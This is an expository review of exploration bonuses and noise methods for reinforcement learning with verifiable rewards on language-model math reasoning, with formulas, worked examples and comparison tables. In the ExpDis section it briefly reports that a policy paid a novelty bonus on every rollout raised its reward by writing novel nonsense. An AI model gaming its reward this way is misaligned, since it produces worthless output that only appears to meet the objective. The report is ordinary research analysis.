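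The other version, UCB-Con, subtracts a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus is positive for answers with a count below four and negative for those with a count above four. For Qwen, a new wrong answer then adds 0.10 to the advantage, and one with a count of 100 subtracts 0.08. On MATH the constant was 1, so the bonus can only be zero or negative. Both versions drop the bonus when every rollout in a group is correct, because it would push the policy away from a correct answer for being common.

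The benefit of the constant is hard to explain because subtracting the same number from every rollout's advantage leaves the average update unchanged, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. UCB-Con's better test scores must then come from the particular samples in each batch, details of the optimizer, or the rule about all-correct groups, which they describe only for the versions with a baseline.

They also give a theoretical argument for counting answers. Suppose that one line of reasoning in a thousand leads to the right answer, and that a learner tries lines at random. It needs about 1,000 attempts on average. Knowing that there are only 50 possible answers helps only if reaching a wrong one lets the learner avoid other lines that end in the same place, because otherwise it can't tell where an untried line will lead. If it can rule out 90% of all lines in this way, it needs at most 100 attempts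 on average. The argument therefore depends on the assumption that the policy generalises from one failed line of reasoning to similar ones.

### Novelty over a whole run and within a batch

Counting answers over the whole run encourages a policy to try many of them during training, but doesn't guarantee that the finished policy gives varied answers. In the extreme case, all eight rollouts could give the same answer, whichever has the lowest count, then all switch to another in the next epoch.

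Song and colleagues call this historical exploration and contrast it with batch exploration, which penalizes repetition among the current rollouts. Their Batch method replaces the count bonus with

−(1/n) × (number of other rollouts in the group with the same answer),

where n is the size of the group. If seven of eight rollouts answer 0, each of the seven gets −0.75 and the eighth gets 0, before multiplying by c. This method has the opposite failure. A policy could give the same eight answers in every epoch and never be penalized, although it would explore nothing new. A positive version, which paid 1 for each answer that no other rollout shared, made no meaningful difference.

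The table gives pass@1 and then pass@32 in percent, averaged over MATH-500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC23 (another set of American competition problems) and over three training runs. All rows except the first are for the last checkpoint.

| Method | Llama, trained on MATH | Llama, DAPO | Qwen, MATH | Qwen, DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, best checkpoint | 23.1 / 46.5 | 21.8 / 47.4 | 38.5 / 63.4 | 40.3 / 62.7 |
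| GRPO | 21.5 / 39.5 | 19.6 / 36.2 | 38.1 / 59.3 | 39.9 / 58.0 |
| Plain count bonus | 23.3 / 42.5 | 20.8 / 38.8 | 37.2 / 58.2 | 39.2 / 58.0 |
| UCB-Mean | 23.3 / 41.4 | 22.1 / 37.2 | 38.7 / 58.6 | 40.7 / 60.3 |
| UCB-Con | 22.8 / 41.7 | 24.2 / 39.3 | 39.1 / 57.8 | 41.9 / 58.9 |
| Batch | 23.8 / 42.6 | 22.7 / 41.0 | 38.2 / 61.0 | 41.2 / 59.4 |

At the last checkpoint, Batch beats GRPO at pass@32 in all four settings, by 1.4 to 4.8 points. UCB-Con beats GRPO at pass@1 in all four, by 1.0 to 4.6 points, but its pass@32 is lower than GRPO's for Qwen trained on MATH. These results roughly fit the distinction between the two kinds of exploration, though some of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

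Plain GRPO's best checkpoint (first row) had a higher pass@32 than any method's last checkpoint. In the main comparison, the last checkpoint is at step 700, after about 24 passes over MATH or 47 over the DAPO problems. The bonuses slow the decline in pass@32 that such long training causes, but stopping GRPO earlier would have preserved more, even if its best score, picked with hindsight, is partly luck. The evidence for the bonuses is stronger on pass@1, where UCB-Con's last checkpoint beats GRPO's best one in three of the four settings.

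The extra variety that the penalty preserved was mostly among wrong answers. Song and colleagues counted the distinct answers in groups of eight rollouts. On questions the policy had solved, GRPO, UCB-Con and Batch all averaged 2.3. On unsolved questions, GRPO averaged 4.8, UCB-Con 4.9 and Batch 5.4. Batch also raised token entropy from 0.096 to 0.153 in wrong responses, though with large differences between runs, and hardly changed it in correct ones. Variety among wrong answers can be useful for finding a first solution, but it is weak evidence about whether the policy keeps several ways of solving a problem.

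During training, the bonus had its largest effect on the 996 questions that Llama had previously failed in all 512 attempts. UCB-Con and Batch both solved more of these questions than GRPO and tried more distinct answers. But training on such questions did not meaningfully improve test scores with any method.

### Rewarding unlikely proofs

Answer counts don't work for mathematical proofs, because the whole text is the answer. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) studies proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. Guessing a correct proof by luck is almost impossible, and people normally generate hundreds of attempts with a model, so pass@k at large k matters in practice.

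They found that GRPO usually raised the probability of correct proofs that were already likely, and almost never that of the least likely ones. They suspected the optimizer was the cause, since GRPO's objective doesn't favour likely responses. Yao and colleagues' formula for single tokens suggests a simpler reason, which is that a common option's logit rises faster than a rare one's even when both have the same advantage.

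The unlikeliness reward counteracts this by paying less for likely proofs. He and colleagues rank the G rollouts for a theorem by their probability under the current policy, with the most likely one first, and set

reward = R × (1 − 0.25 × (G − rank)/G),

where R is the verifier's 0 or 1. Suppose that two of eight rollouts pass, one of them the most likely of the group (rank 0) and the other the least likely (rank 7). Their rewards become 0.75 and 0.97, and their advantages 1.42 and 2.00, where plain GRPO would give both 1.73. A failing rollout still gets a reward of 0 however unusual it is. Groups in which all rollouts pass or all fail stay out of the update.

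The experiment started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model trained on existing proofs, and made one pass over 9,600 theorems with 32 attempts at each. Without further training, the model proved 7,707 of them. Plain GRPO proved 7,860 during training, and the full recipe with the unlikeliness reward proved 8,065. Because training covered each theorem only once, the extra proofs reflect what the policy had learned from other theorems. On 200 held-out theorems, plain GRPO had a lower pass@k than the starting model at large k, while the full recipe had a higher one, though its pass@1 and pass@2 were slightly lower.

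The recipe also raises the weight of the KL penalty from 0.02 to 0.10 and goes over each batch of rollouts twice. These two changes account for much of the gain. With them and no unlikeliness reward, the policy proved 8,008 theorems. He and colleagues suggest that likely proofs reach the clipping limit during the first pass, so the second pass mostly reinforces unlikely ones. More passes also increased the number of distinct proofs. In ordinary mathematics, however, Jin and colleagues found that reusing rollouts made entropy fall faster, so the effect of reuse may depend on the task or on the measure.

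### Novelty in hidden states

Answer counts and probabilities don't directly measure the content of the reasoning. RepExp, the method that Tuyls and colleagues use to define their bonus, tries to capture that content through the network's hidden states. A hidden state is the list of numbers, typically thousands, that the network computes at a token just before turning them into next-token probabilities. RepExp averages the last layer's hidden states over all tokens of a response to give one vector h per response. In the selection experiment described below, averaging needed less than half as many samples as taking the vector at the last token.

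The next step is a matrix that summarises which directions the group's vectors cover:

Σ = λI + h₁h₁ᵀ + … + hₖhₖᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and λ > 0 is a regularisation constant that keeps Σ invertible. The bonus for response i is then

bᵢ = hᵢᵀ Σ⁻¹ hᵢ.

It is called an elliptical bonus because the vectors with equal bonuses form an ellipse, or its counterpart in more dimensions.

Suppose three responses have the vectors (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and λ = 1. The two copies of (1, 0) add 2 to the upper left entry of Σ, and (0, 1) adds 1 to the lower right entry. The identity matrix adds 1 to both, so Σ is a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 2. Its inverse has entries 1/3 and 1/2, so the two identical responses each get a bonus of 1/3, and the one that differs gets a larger bonus of 1/2.

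If m responses share one direction and no others overlap with it, each gets a bonus of 1/(m + 1). The bonus therefore shrinks as more responses match, like a count-based bonus, but it also shrinks for near matches. Replacing (0, 1) with (0.8, 0.6), which points mostly the same way as (1, 0), lowers the third bonus from 0.50 to 0.36. The formula comes from linear regression, where it measures how uncertain a prediction for one vector would be after fitting a model to the others.

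In practice, Tuyls and colleagues first shrink the vectors with a random projection, to 32 numbers in most training runs and 128 for AIME. They also subtract the group's mean vector, which removes what all the responses have in common. In the three-vector example, this changes the bonuses to 0.10, 0.10 and 0.38, so the odd one out gets about four times as much as each of the others instead of one and a half times.

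### Choosing which responses to check

Tuyls and colleagues tested the bonus without any training. They generated a large pool of responses to each question, 6,400 for most benchmarks, and measured how many a verifier would have to check to find a correct one. RepExp picks the first response at random, then repeatedly picks the one with the highest bonus relative to those already chosen, without knowing which are correct. If every response is instead picked at random, the expected number of checks is (N + 1)/(c + 1), where N is the size of the pool and c is the number of correct responses. This is about 100 if 63 of the 6,400 are correct.

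With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, RepExp beat random picking by over 50% on school word problems, competition mathematics, short Python programs and the Game of 24, a form of Countdown where the target is always 24. The gains were largest on hard questions. Stronger models benefited more, and the weakest, such as the 0.5B version of Qwen2.5, gained nothing or did worse, presumably because their hidden states contain less useful information.

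The method also failed when the pool came from sampling at a high temperature. Such responses are often incoherent, and incoherent text can look novel in its hidden states as well as in its token probabilities. The procedure reduces only the amount of checking, because the model must still generate the whole pool, so it suits fields where checking takes more resources than generation. In a trial with protein sequences, random picking needed 240 sequences on average to find a plausible one and RepExp needed 6.7, although a structure-prediction program, not a laboratory, judged plausibility.

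### Training with the elliptical bonus

Tuyls and colleagues train with GRPO, using eight rollouts per problem, and add 0.01 times the bonus to the verifier's reward. They compute a new matrix for each group, so the bonus measures novelty within the batch, not relative to earlier epochs.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately for three tests, using each benchmark's own training problems for MATH and GSM8K and 4,096 problems from DAPO's training set for AIME 2024. On AIME, the RepExp policy's pass@80 matched the GRPO policy's pass@256, so RepExp needed about a third as many attempts for the same chance of success. Across the three tests, GRPO needed 3.2 to 13.4 times as many attempts as RepExp. GRPO fell below the starting model at large k, while RepExp matched or improved on it.

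RepExp had mixed results against the unlikeliness reward. On MATH and GSM8K, RepExp roughly matched or beat it from k = 2 upwards. On AIME, RepExp was slightly worse until k reached 64 and better after that. The comparison used the unlikeliness reward without the higher KL penalty and the second pass over each batch. That is a fair way to compare two rewards, but it doesn't show how RepExp would do against the full recipe, in which the other changes contributed much of the gain.

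A large saving in attempts can also reflect a small difference in success rate, because pass@k rises slowly at large k. If pass@k rises by two percentage points with each doubling of k, a 3.2-fold saving corresponds to 3.4 points, or about one AIME problem out of 30. Tuyls and colleagues averaged three training runs, which reduces noise, but they used the same 30 problems to pick the checkpoint and to test it. Each training step also took about 1.37 times as long as with GRPO.

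The details of the reward make it unclear where the bonus has much effect. Tuyls and colleagues leave it out of groups where every rollout fails, because including it hurt performance. Plain GRPO learns nothing from these groups, and they are where an exploration bonus seems most needed. In groups with both passes and failures, the bonus is at most 0.01, which hardly matters. With two passes out of eight, it can change an advantage of 1.73 by about 0.02.

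When every rollout in a group passes, by contrast, the rewards differ only through the bonus, so dividing by the standard deviation gives even a tiny bonus as much effect as a large one. With the usual GRPO formula, RepExp therefore matters most on problems that the policy already solves reliably, where it protects rare correct routes rather than helping the policy find new ones.

The bonus could still help indirectly with unsolved problems. If narrowing on solved problems spreads to unsolved ones, as Song and colleagues found, preserving several approaches to solved problems may prevent that spread. This would explain how RepExp improves pass@k at large k without any bonus on failures, but neither experiment tests this explanation. A direct test would compare a version that gives the bonus only in all-correct groups with one that never gives it in those groups.

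Tuyls and colleagues also found evidence that the policy goes beyond its starting point. They sampled one response per MATH problem from each policy and measured how likely the base model was to write it. GRPO's responses were more likely than the base model's own, and RepExp's were less likely. RepExp's result could come from unusual solution methods or from unusual wording, and the comparison includes wrong responses as well as correct ones.

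### What each bonus rewards

Substitution and factoring lead to the same final answer for the nested-root equation, so a method that counts answers treats them as identical. The other two methods may distinguish them.

| Method | What it compares | Two routes to the same answer | One route in new words | Group with no correct rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB-Con | Final answers over the whole run | No difference | No difference | Favours rarely tried answers |
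| Batch | Final answers in the group | No difference | No difference | Favours unrepeated answers |
| Unlikeliness | Probabilities of correct responses | Favours the less likely text | Favours the less likely text | No effect |
| RepExp | Averaged hidden states in the group | Favours the rarer one if the vectors differ | May favour new wording | No effect |

If the bonus is based on answer counts, a policy can't earn it by rephrasing. But counting works only where answers are short and few are plausible, which excludes proofs and most programs. The unlikeliness reward works for any text that a verifier can check, but it depends on the probability of the exact wording. Since every added token lowers the probability of a response, this reward may also favour long responses over short ones.

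RepExp comes closest to rewarding a different method, if the hidden states reflect the method, which is uncertain. Lee and colleagues found that distances between embeddings, which are vectors similar to hidden states, became unreliable once solutions used more than two approaches. None of the three studies had anyone judge how many distinct methods the policies used, so their evidence for diversity is limited to pass@k and counts of distinct answers or texts.

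A bonus added to the trained policy's own reward can also hurt performance. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) found in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* that another novelty bonus slightly lowered DAPO's accuracy in mathematics and weakened general abilities.

Training directly for pass@K avoids having to choose a bonus and its weight. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) do this in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* by crediting each rollout with how much it improves the best of K attempts. With pass-or-fail rewards, the credit for a correct rollout is the chance that K − 1 others all fail. If K = 4 and two of eight rollouts pass, the credit is 0.57 before subtracting a baseline. A correct rollout therefore gets more credit on a hard problem than on an easy one. But this objective still preserves rare approaches only where they solve problems that the common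 approach doesn't.

### Tests on changed questions

Neither Song and colleagues nor Tuyls and colleagues test their policies on deliberately changed inputs, such as reworded prompts or a different task. They judge the bonuses by accuracy and diversity on standard mathematics benchmarks. Training on MATH and testing on AIME, which is harder, comes closest to a shift, but Song and colleagues report only averages that mix AIME with easier tests.

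In the theorem-proving study, He and colleagues tested mostly on theorems from the same source as the training set, because results on miniF2F, a standard benchmark, were inconsistent. They attributed this partly to distribution shift. In a final, larger run, their recipe raised pass@128 from 83.1% to 88.8% on theorems from the training source and from 49.2% to 50.6% on miniF2F. A public model trained with GRPO from the same starting point reached 87.5% and 51.2%, respectively. The comparison is loose because the two models had different training data, but it gives no sign that rewarding unlikely proofs helped more on unfamiliar theorems.

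He and colleagues did find such a benefit in a small artificial experiment in the same paper. They trained a tiny network to pick one of 128 options, and an option passed if its hidden score for the current situation was at least 1. They then raised the passing score to 5. With plain GRPO, pass@32 on this harder version fell during training to nearly the level of random choice, while the unlikeliness reward improved it substantially.

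The robustness hypothesis predicts this result, but the test is unusually favorable to it. Every option that scores 5 also scores at least 1, so a policy that kept all its correct options was certain to keep the ones it would need, which is not guaranteed with harder mathematics problems.

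## Exploring with a different policy from the one being trained

Adding a novelty bonus to the reward changes the policy that people will eventually use, so any damage from the bonus ends up in that policy. An alternative is to let one policy explore and train another on what it finds. The idea is older than RLVR. Go-Explore, a 2021 method for hard games, searches for high-scoring sequences of moves and then trains a dependable policy to imitate them. In October 2026, Punjwani and Goldblum proposed a version for language models called Exploration-Distillation (ExpDis).

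ExpDis discards the exploring policy and keeps only some of its written solutions, because exploration could damage abilities that the verifier never checks. A mathematics verifier tests a tiny part of what a language model knows, so a model could forget most of Wikipedia and still earn full reward. Training on that reward would not repair the loss.

### Random network distillation

ExpDis measures novelty with two small networks, a technique from *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018). The target network has random weights that never change. The predictor network learns to reproduce the target's output on the inputs the learner encounters. The predictor's error shrinks on familiar inputs and stays large on unfamiliar ones, so it can measure novelty.

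The 2018 paper tested this on handwritten digits by training the predictor on images of zeros mixed with varying numbers of another digit. The more often the other digit appeared in training, the smaller the predictor's error on new images of it. The method fails if the predictor learns to match the target everywhere, because the error then gives no signal.

For a language model, the inputs are hidden states. Punjwani and Goldblum take them from layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network, and average them over the tokens of the response. The bonus is

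novelty = (1/3) × Σ ‖target(h) − predictor(h)‖ / √512,

where the sum runs over the three layers, h is the averaged hidden state at that layer, and 512 is the number of outputs of each small network. The elliptical bonus of Tuyls and colleagues also compares hidden states, but only within one group of rollouts, whereas the predictor keeps learning throughout a run.

The exploring policy, or explorer, trains with DAPO on the reward

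reward = correctness + λ × novelty (correct rollouts only) − length penalty,

where correctness is +1 or −1, the penalty for very long responses is at most 1, and λ is usually 0.5. A correct rollout therefore gets at least 0 and a wrong one at most −1, whatever the value of λ. When Punjwani and Goldblum paid the bonus on all rollouts, training became unstable, because the policy could raise its reward by writing novel nonsense.

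Suppose two of eight rollouts pass, with novelty scores of 0.2 and 0.6. With λ = 0.5, their rewards are 1.1 and 1.3, and the six failures each get −1. Under GRPO's formula, the passes get advantages of 1.62 and 1.83, and each failure gets −0.58. Without the bonus, both passes would get 1.73. The bonus has no effect if every rollout fails, so it can't directly help the explorer find its first solution to a problem.

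### From explorer to student

The explorer starts as a copy of the base model. After it is trained, a filter removes every response that is wrong, exceeds a token limit or repeats itself in a loop. The filter then keeps only the shortest remaining response for each problem, so that problems the explorer often solves don't dominate. It keeps at most 500 responses per round.

A second copy of the base model, the student, learns to imitate these responses for two passes through the data. It then trains with DAPO on correctness alone. The full version repeats this process over four rounds, with new problems in each round and λ falling from 0.75 to 0.25. In each later round, the explorers and the student start from the previous round's student. Several explorers can also run in parallel and pool their responses.

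Punjwani and Goldblum tested this on Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and Mistral's Ministral-3-3B. Every method got 300 reinforcement learning updates, each on four problems with 16 rollouts. ExpDis used 200 of these updates to train explorers and 100 to train students. An extra baseline ran DAPO for 1,200 updates. The table gives pass@1 and then pass@64 in percent, averaged over MATH500, Minerva and three years of AIME.

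| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 43.4 / 73.8 | 61.1 / 79.9 | 28.0 / 56.5 |
| DAPO | 45.6 / 74.6 | 62.6 / 81.1 | 29.6 / 60.1 |
| DAPO, four times as long | 47.3 / 76.2 | 63.6 / 82.8 | 30.9 / 62.4 |
| DAPO with the bonus | 45.1 / 74.4 | 62.2 / 80.8 | 29.2 / 59.2 |
| ExpDis, one round | 48.9 / 77.8 | 64.7 / 84.5 | 32.2 / 64.6 |
| ExpDis, full | 51.8 / 83.0 | 66.5 / 87.6 | 34.8 / 72.6 |

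With the same number of updates, the full version beats DAPO by 3.9 to 6.2 points at pass@1 and by 6.5 to 12.4 at pass@64. Plain DAPO's pass@64 is above the base model's for all three models, so these short runs can test whether exploration adds to pass@k, but not whether it prevents the decline at large k seen in long training.

### The same bonus without a separate explorer

In the key control, Punjwani and Goldblum added the same bonus directly to DAPO's reward, with λ = 0.5. Compared with plain DAPO, this lowered pass@1 by 0.55 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 0.38 for Qwen3-4B and 0.42 for Ministral-3-3B, and pass@64 by 0.21, 0.32 and 0.90 points respectively. They also trained with weights from 0.25 to 2, using three random seeds, and report that the bonus lowered average mathematics accuracy.

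It did raise diversity by simple measures. On AIME 2024, the number of distinct final answers per problem rose from 8.5 to 9.4 for Qwen3-1.7B and from 3.8 to 4.2 for Qwen3-4B. Each AIME problem has one right answer, so the extra answers were wrong.

More worryingly, DAPO with the bonus fell below the base model on tests of abilities that the verifier didn't check: general knowledge (MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Redux), graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and instruction following (IFEval). ExpDis avoided this damage. Punjwani and Goldblum call the drops modest and only speculate that larger runs would do more harm. The bonus also tended to make an explorer's reasoning support its final answer less well, which a verifier that checks only the answer would miss.

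The learning rate may have contributed. The explorers and the DAPO baselines used 5 × 10⁻⁶, while the student's reinforcement learning used 1 × 10⁻⁶. Larger steps move a model further from its starting point, so a lower rate might avoid some of the damage.

### Two rows that follow a formula

Two rows of the results table look calculated rather than measured. Punjwani and Goldblum report 21 scores for DAPO with the bonus, covering three models and seven values of k. Each is within 0.01 points of three quarters of plain DAPO's score plus one quarter of the base model's. For Qwen3-1.7B at pass@1, for example, 0.75 × 45.63 + 0.25 × 43.42 = 45.08, which is the published figure. The 21 scores for the longer DAPO run are just as close to the midpoint between the scores for plain DAPO and single-round ExpDis.

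Separate training runs wouldn't line up like this by chance. A more direct sign is that no single evaluation could produce the 38.05% score given for the longer run of Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2025. With 64 responses to each of 30 problems, 730 correct responses would give 38.02% and 731 would give 38.07%. The scores for plain DAPO and single-round ExpDis do correspond to whole numbers of correct responses. The diversity figures have a similar problem, since those for Qwen3-4B equal the Qwen3-1.7B figures multiplied by a constant.

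There may be an innocent explanation, such as placeholders left in a draft. Until someone finds one, the sizes of the drops in mathematics and the claim that ExpDis beats a DAPO run four times as long deserve little confidence. The comparison with the ordinary DAPO run isn't affected in the same way. The code and checkpoints are public, so other researchers can repeat the control.

### Direct bonuses that helped

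Other studies found that a direct bonus improved results. One of them, *Navigate the Unknown* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), also uses random network distillation, but it gives the bonus only to incorrect rollouts, the reverse of the rule in ExpDis. The bonus is added after the advantages are computed, so it can't turn a reward into a penalty through the group comparison. With one pass in a group of five, each failure has an advantage of −0.5. The bonus for the most novel failure in the batch can be as large as 0.5, enough to cancel the penalty. In a group with no passes, the bonus is the only signal, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat its most unusual failures. The bonus shrinks as training goes on.

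| | Punjwani and Goldblum | Gao and colleagues | Tuyls and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | Random network distillation on hidden states | Random network distillation on whole responses | Elliptical |
| Paid on | Correct rollouts | Incorrect rollouts | All, except in groups with no pass |
| Weight | 0.5 | Up to 0.5, decaying | 0.01 |
| Starting model | Qwen3 and Ministral, already refined | Mainly Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
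| Batch | 4 problems, groups of 16 | 512, groups of 5 | Groups of 8 |
| Main measure | Pass@1 to pass@64, general abilities | Accuracy | Pass@k up to 256 |
| Effect of a direct bonus | Slightly worse mathematics | Better accuracy | Better pass@k at large k |

The starting model is a plausible reason for the difference. The Qwen3 models had already learned from larger models trained by reinforcement learning, and DAPO added only one or two points to them. Qwen2.5-3B had much more to gain on Countdown. On problems with four numbers, adding the bonus to GRPO raised accuracy from 38.7% to 47.4%, though scores varied by about five points between runs. Adding it to DAPO raised accuracy by only 2.3 points, from 46.9% to 49.2%.

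Batch size may also matter. With only four problems per update, the predictor is trained on few different responses before it has to score novelty. The problem is more extreme in the full version of ExpDis, where gains peaked at four rounds with three explorers each, leaving each explorer 16 or 17 updates per round. The predictor restarts from scratch each time and takes one training step per update, so it has little time to learn which responses are familiar.

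The choice of which rollouts receive the bonus matters less than one might expect. When Gao and colleagues added it to the reward for every rollout, accuracy on a mix of three- and four-number Countdown problems rose from 67.1% to 69.4%. Restricting it to incorrect rollouts gave 70.7%, and adding it after the advantages were computed gave 71.3%. Each figure varied by about two points between runs. Countdown responses are short and have a narrow format, which may leave less room for novel but meaningless text than a 32,768-token response.

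The studies use different measures too, and those with positive results didn't test for damage to general knowledge. A bonus could have raised their mathematics scores while harming other abilities. Higher scores also don't mean more varied solutions. On AIME 2024, Gao and colleagues report a pass@1 of 36.7% with the bonus and 30.0% without. In both cases pass@8 was identical to pass@1, so seven more attempts solved no additional problems.

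They also ran a small test on changed inputs, in which policies trained only on four-number problems were evaluated on the mixed set, which should be easier. Accuracy dropped from 47.3% to 38.8% with the bonus and from 38.3% to 33.7% without it. The policy trained with the bonus was still more accurate, but its accuracy fell further. Both differences are within the variation between runs, so the results are not evidence for or against the robustness hypothesis.

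Two more studies report gains from a direct bonus. *Count Counts* (2025) uses a small network to estimate how often the policy has reasoned in a similar way before, a modern form of the pseudo-count. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) rewards correct rollouts to which a frozen copy of the starting model assigns low probability. Freezing the copy keeps the measure of novelty fixed, whereas ExpDis measures novelty from hidden states that change as the explorer trains.

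No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, but the doubts about the table leave less conflict to explain. Several studies found that a direct bonus can help in mathematics, and the evidence that it hurts there comes from small drops of uncertain size. The claim that it damages general abilities is separate, and no other study in this group tested it.

### What the ablations isolate

If the drop from the direct bonus is uncertain, the case for a separate explorer depends on where the student's gains come from. Punjwani and Goldblum removed stages of ExpDis one at a time, using only Qwen3-1.7B and AIME 2024.

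| Procedure | Accuracy (%) | Correct responses out of 1,920 |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 50.05 | 961 |
| Imitation of unfiltered responses, then reinforcement learning | 49.79 | 956 |
| Imitation of filtered responses only | 49.84 | 957 |
| Full single round | 52.76 | 1,013 |

The shortened procedures did about as well as DAPO, given that a difference of five responses is noise. So both filtering and the student's own reinforcement learning seem necessary, at least on these 30 problems.

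The table lacks an explorer trained without the novelty bonus. Such an explorer would also produce correct responses, the filter would keep the shortest ones, and a fresh student could learn from them in the same way. DeepSeek-AI did something similar with DeepSeek-R1 without a novelty bonus, imitating filtered responses from one reinforcement learning run before starting another. Without this comparison, the gain could come from imitating short, correct solutions, from restarting with a fresh model, or from the student's lower learning rate, rather than from the bonus.

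Other results also suggest that the details of the bonus matter little. Average accuracy on the five benchmarks was 48.9% with random network distillation, 48.1% with an elliptical bonus, and 47.4% with a bonus based on the distance to the 16 most similar recent responses, compared with 45.6% for DAPO. Either any reasonable measure of novelty works, or most of the improvement comes from the rest of the procedure.

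### Different words or different approaches

ExpDis also provides some evidence on which kind of diversity to aim for. Punjwani and Goldblum measure lexical diversity as the share of four-token sequences in a set of responses that are distinct. For semantic diversity, they group the responses using a classifier, trained by other researchers, that judges whether two solutions take the same approach. They then divide the number of groups by the number of responses. The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2024.

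| Policy | Token entropy | Lexical diversity | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.237 | 0.311 | 0.100 |
| DAPO | 0.251 | 0.308 | 0.096 |
| ExpDis, one round | 0.306 | 0.357 | 0.120 |
| ExpDis, full | 0.391 | 0.339 | 0.143 |

The full version uses more approaches than the single-round version and is more accurate, but its wording is less varied. Over successive rounds, the student's accuracy rose while its lexical diversity declined. DAPO slightly raised entropy but slightly reduced the number of approaches, another sign that entropy is a poor measure of how varied a model's strategies are.

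Pushing the explorer harder, by raising λ from 0.25 to 2, mostly varied its wording and its mistakes. Its lexical diversity rose from 0.40 to 0.55, and its distinct answers per problem rose from 11.6 to 23.6. The student's lexical diversity peaked at 0.36 and then fell to 0.28, below the base model's. Punjwani and Goldblum conclude that lexical diversity is not a useful target for exploration. Lee and colleagues similarly found that most of DIVER's gain in textual diversity came from rewording the same approach.

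Semantic diversity looks more promising, although the count includes wrong responses, so some of the additional approaches may never lead to a correct answer. The classifier was not part of the reward for any policy here, so training did not encourage the policies to fool it. The increase is therefore more credible than those Lee and colleagues saw when they rewarded a judge's verdict directly.

### Noise in the weights

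Training a whole second policy isn't the only way to separate exploration from the policy that people will use. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise*, published at the machine learning conference ICML, make a temporary copy of the policy and disturb its weights:

θ′ = θ + ε, with ε drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

The disturbed copy generates the rollouts, and the update applies to the original weights θ. The noise stays fixed throughout a rollout, which is the main difference from raising the temperature. Temperature adds fresh randomness at every token, so a policy may start factoring the nested-root equation and then switch away from that approach. A disturbed policy that favours factoring at the first step is more likely to keep favouring it. The noise can also change which token ranks highest, which temperature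 never does.

Because a different policy wrote the rollouts, Bai and colleagues weight each token by

w = min( π(token) / π′(token), C ),

where π is the original policy, π′ is the disturbed one and C is a cap. If the noise raised a token's probability from 0.02 to 0.10, the weight is 0.2. The correction thus reduces the influence of just those tokens that the noise made more common. It still helped, raising average pass@256 on five mathematics benchmarks from 74.3% to 76.9%. Without it, the method did about as well as plain GRPO.

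The best version adjusts the noise level σ during training. Before each batch, it draws two responses per problem from the original policy and increases the noise if they are unusually similar and confident, which slows training by about 8%. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pass@256 was 74.7% with GRPO, 77.1% with fixed noise and 79.5% with adjusted noise. Pass@2 also rose, from 42.7% to 44.1%. The benefit was much smaller for Qwen3-4B-Base, where fixed noise raised pass@256 from 72.0% to 72.5% and lowered pass@1 from 33.8% to 31.9%.

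Bai and colleagues argue that consistent noise matters most for long reasoning. On AIME 2024, where responses averaged about 2,000 tokens, their method reached a pass@256 of 81.6%, compared with 72.7% for the best training temperature. On AIME 2025, where responses were half as long, it led by only 0.6 points. This pattern fits their argument, but the AIME 2024 lead amounts to fewer than three problems. The conference abstract also reports robust performance on unfamiliar science and coding tests.

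A later study, *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych, 2026), suggests that one disturbed policy at a time may be too few. Its optimizer learns how much noise to add to each weight. With a single disturbed policy per update, average pass@1 was 0.3 points below GRPO's for one 7B model and 0.8 above it for another. Splitting each group of 16 rollouts among four disturbed policies gave gains of 1.1 and 1.5 points, with standard errors of about half a point or less on each score. GRPO used a different optimizer, which may account for some of the gains. The comparison measured only pass@1, which doesn't show how many solutions a policy keeps.

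### Noise after the prompt

EDEN, an October 2026 method from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Policy Rollouts*, leaves the weights alone and disturbs the input. A language model turns each token of the prompt into a vector called an embedding. For four of the 16 rollouts per problem, EDEN adds one extra vector after the prompt:

e′ = e + ρ × (‖e‖ / √d) × z,

where e is the embedding of an ordinary token, called the anchor, d is its number of dimensions, and z is random noise. With ρ = 0.18, the noise is about 18% as long as the anchor and turns it by roughly ten degrees. The four rollouts share an anchor, drawn from a fixed set of eight, but each gets its own noise. The extra vector can influence every token that follows.

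The update then treats the disturbed rollouts as responses to the original prompt. EDEN uses only those with the largest advantages, positive or negative, and reduces their weight in the update. It applies no correction like the one for weight noise, so the policy learns from text it might rarely have written without the extra vector.

On six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average pass@1 was 58.9% with GRPO and 61.3% with EDEN, and its pass@8 rose from 70.9% to 74.0%. For the 7B model, pass@1 rose from 64.9% to 65.5% and pass@8 from 74.4% to 78.0%. Pass@256 on AIME 2024 and 2025 rose by 6.7 points for each model, or four of the 60 problems. On the 1.5B model, a higher temperature and Clip-Higher raised pass@8 by at most one point.

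Both the anchor and the noise seem to matter. In tests on Qwen2.5-0.5B, pass@8 was 66.4% with GRPO and 69.0% with EDEN. It was 66.5% with the anchor alone and 65.5% with the noise alone. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to a shared direction with small variations around it. They also found that, late in training, all rollouts got the same reward in 53% of EDEN's groups, compared with 58% of GRPO's.

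In EDEN, the policy writes some rollouts from an altered input, but the update removes the alteration before assigning credit to the response. The policy therefore learns to give more varied responses to the original prompt, but gets no direct practice at answering correctly when the prompt is reworded or otherwise changed.

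## The theorem linking randomness to robustness, and its limits

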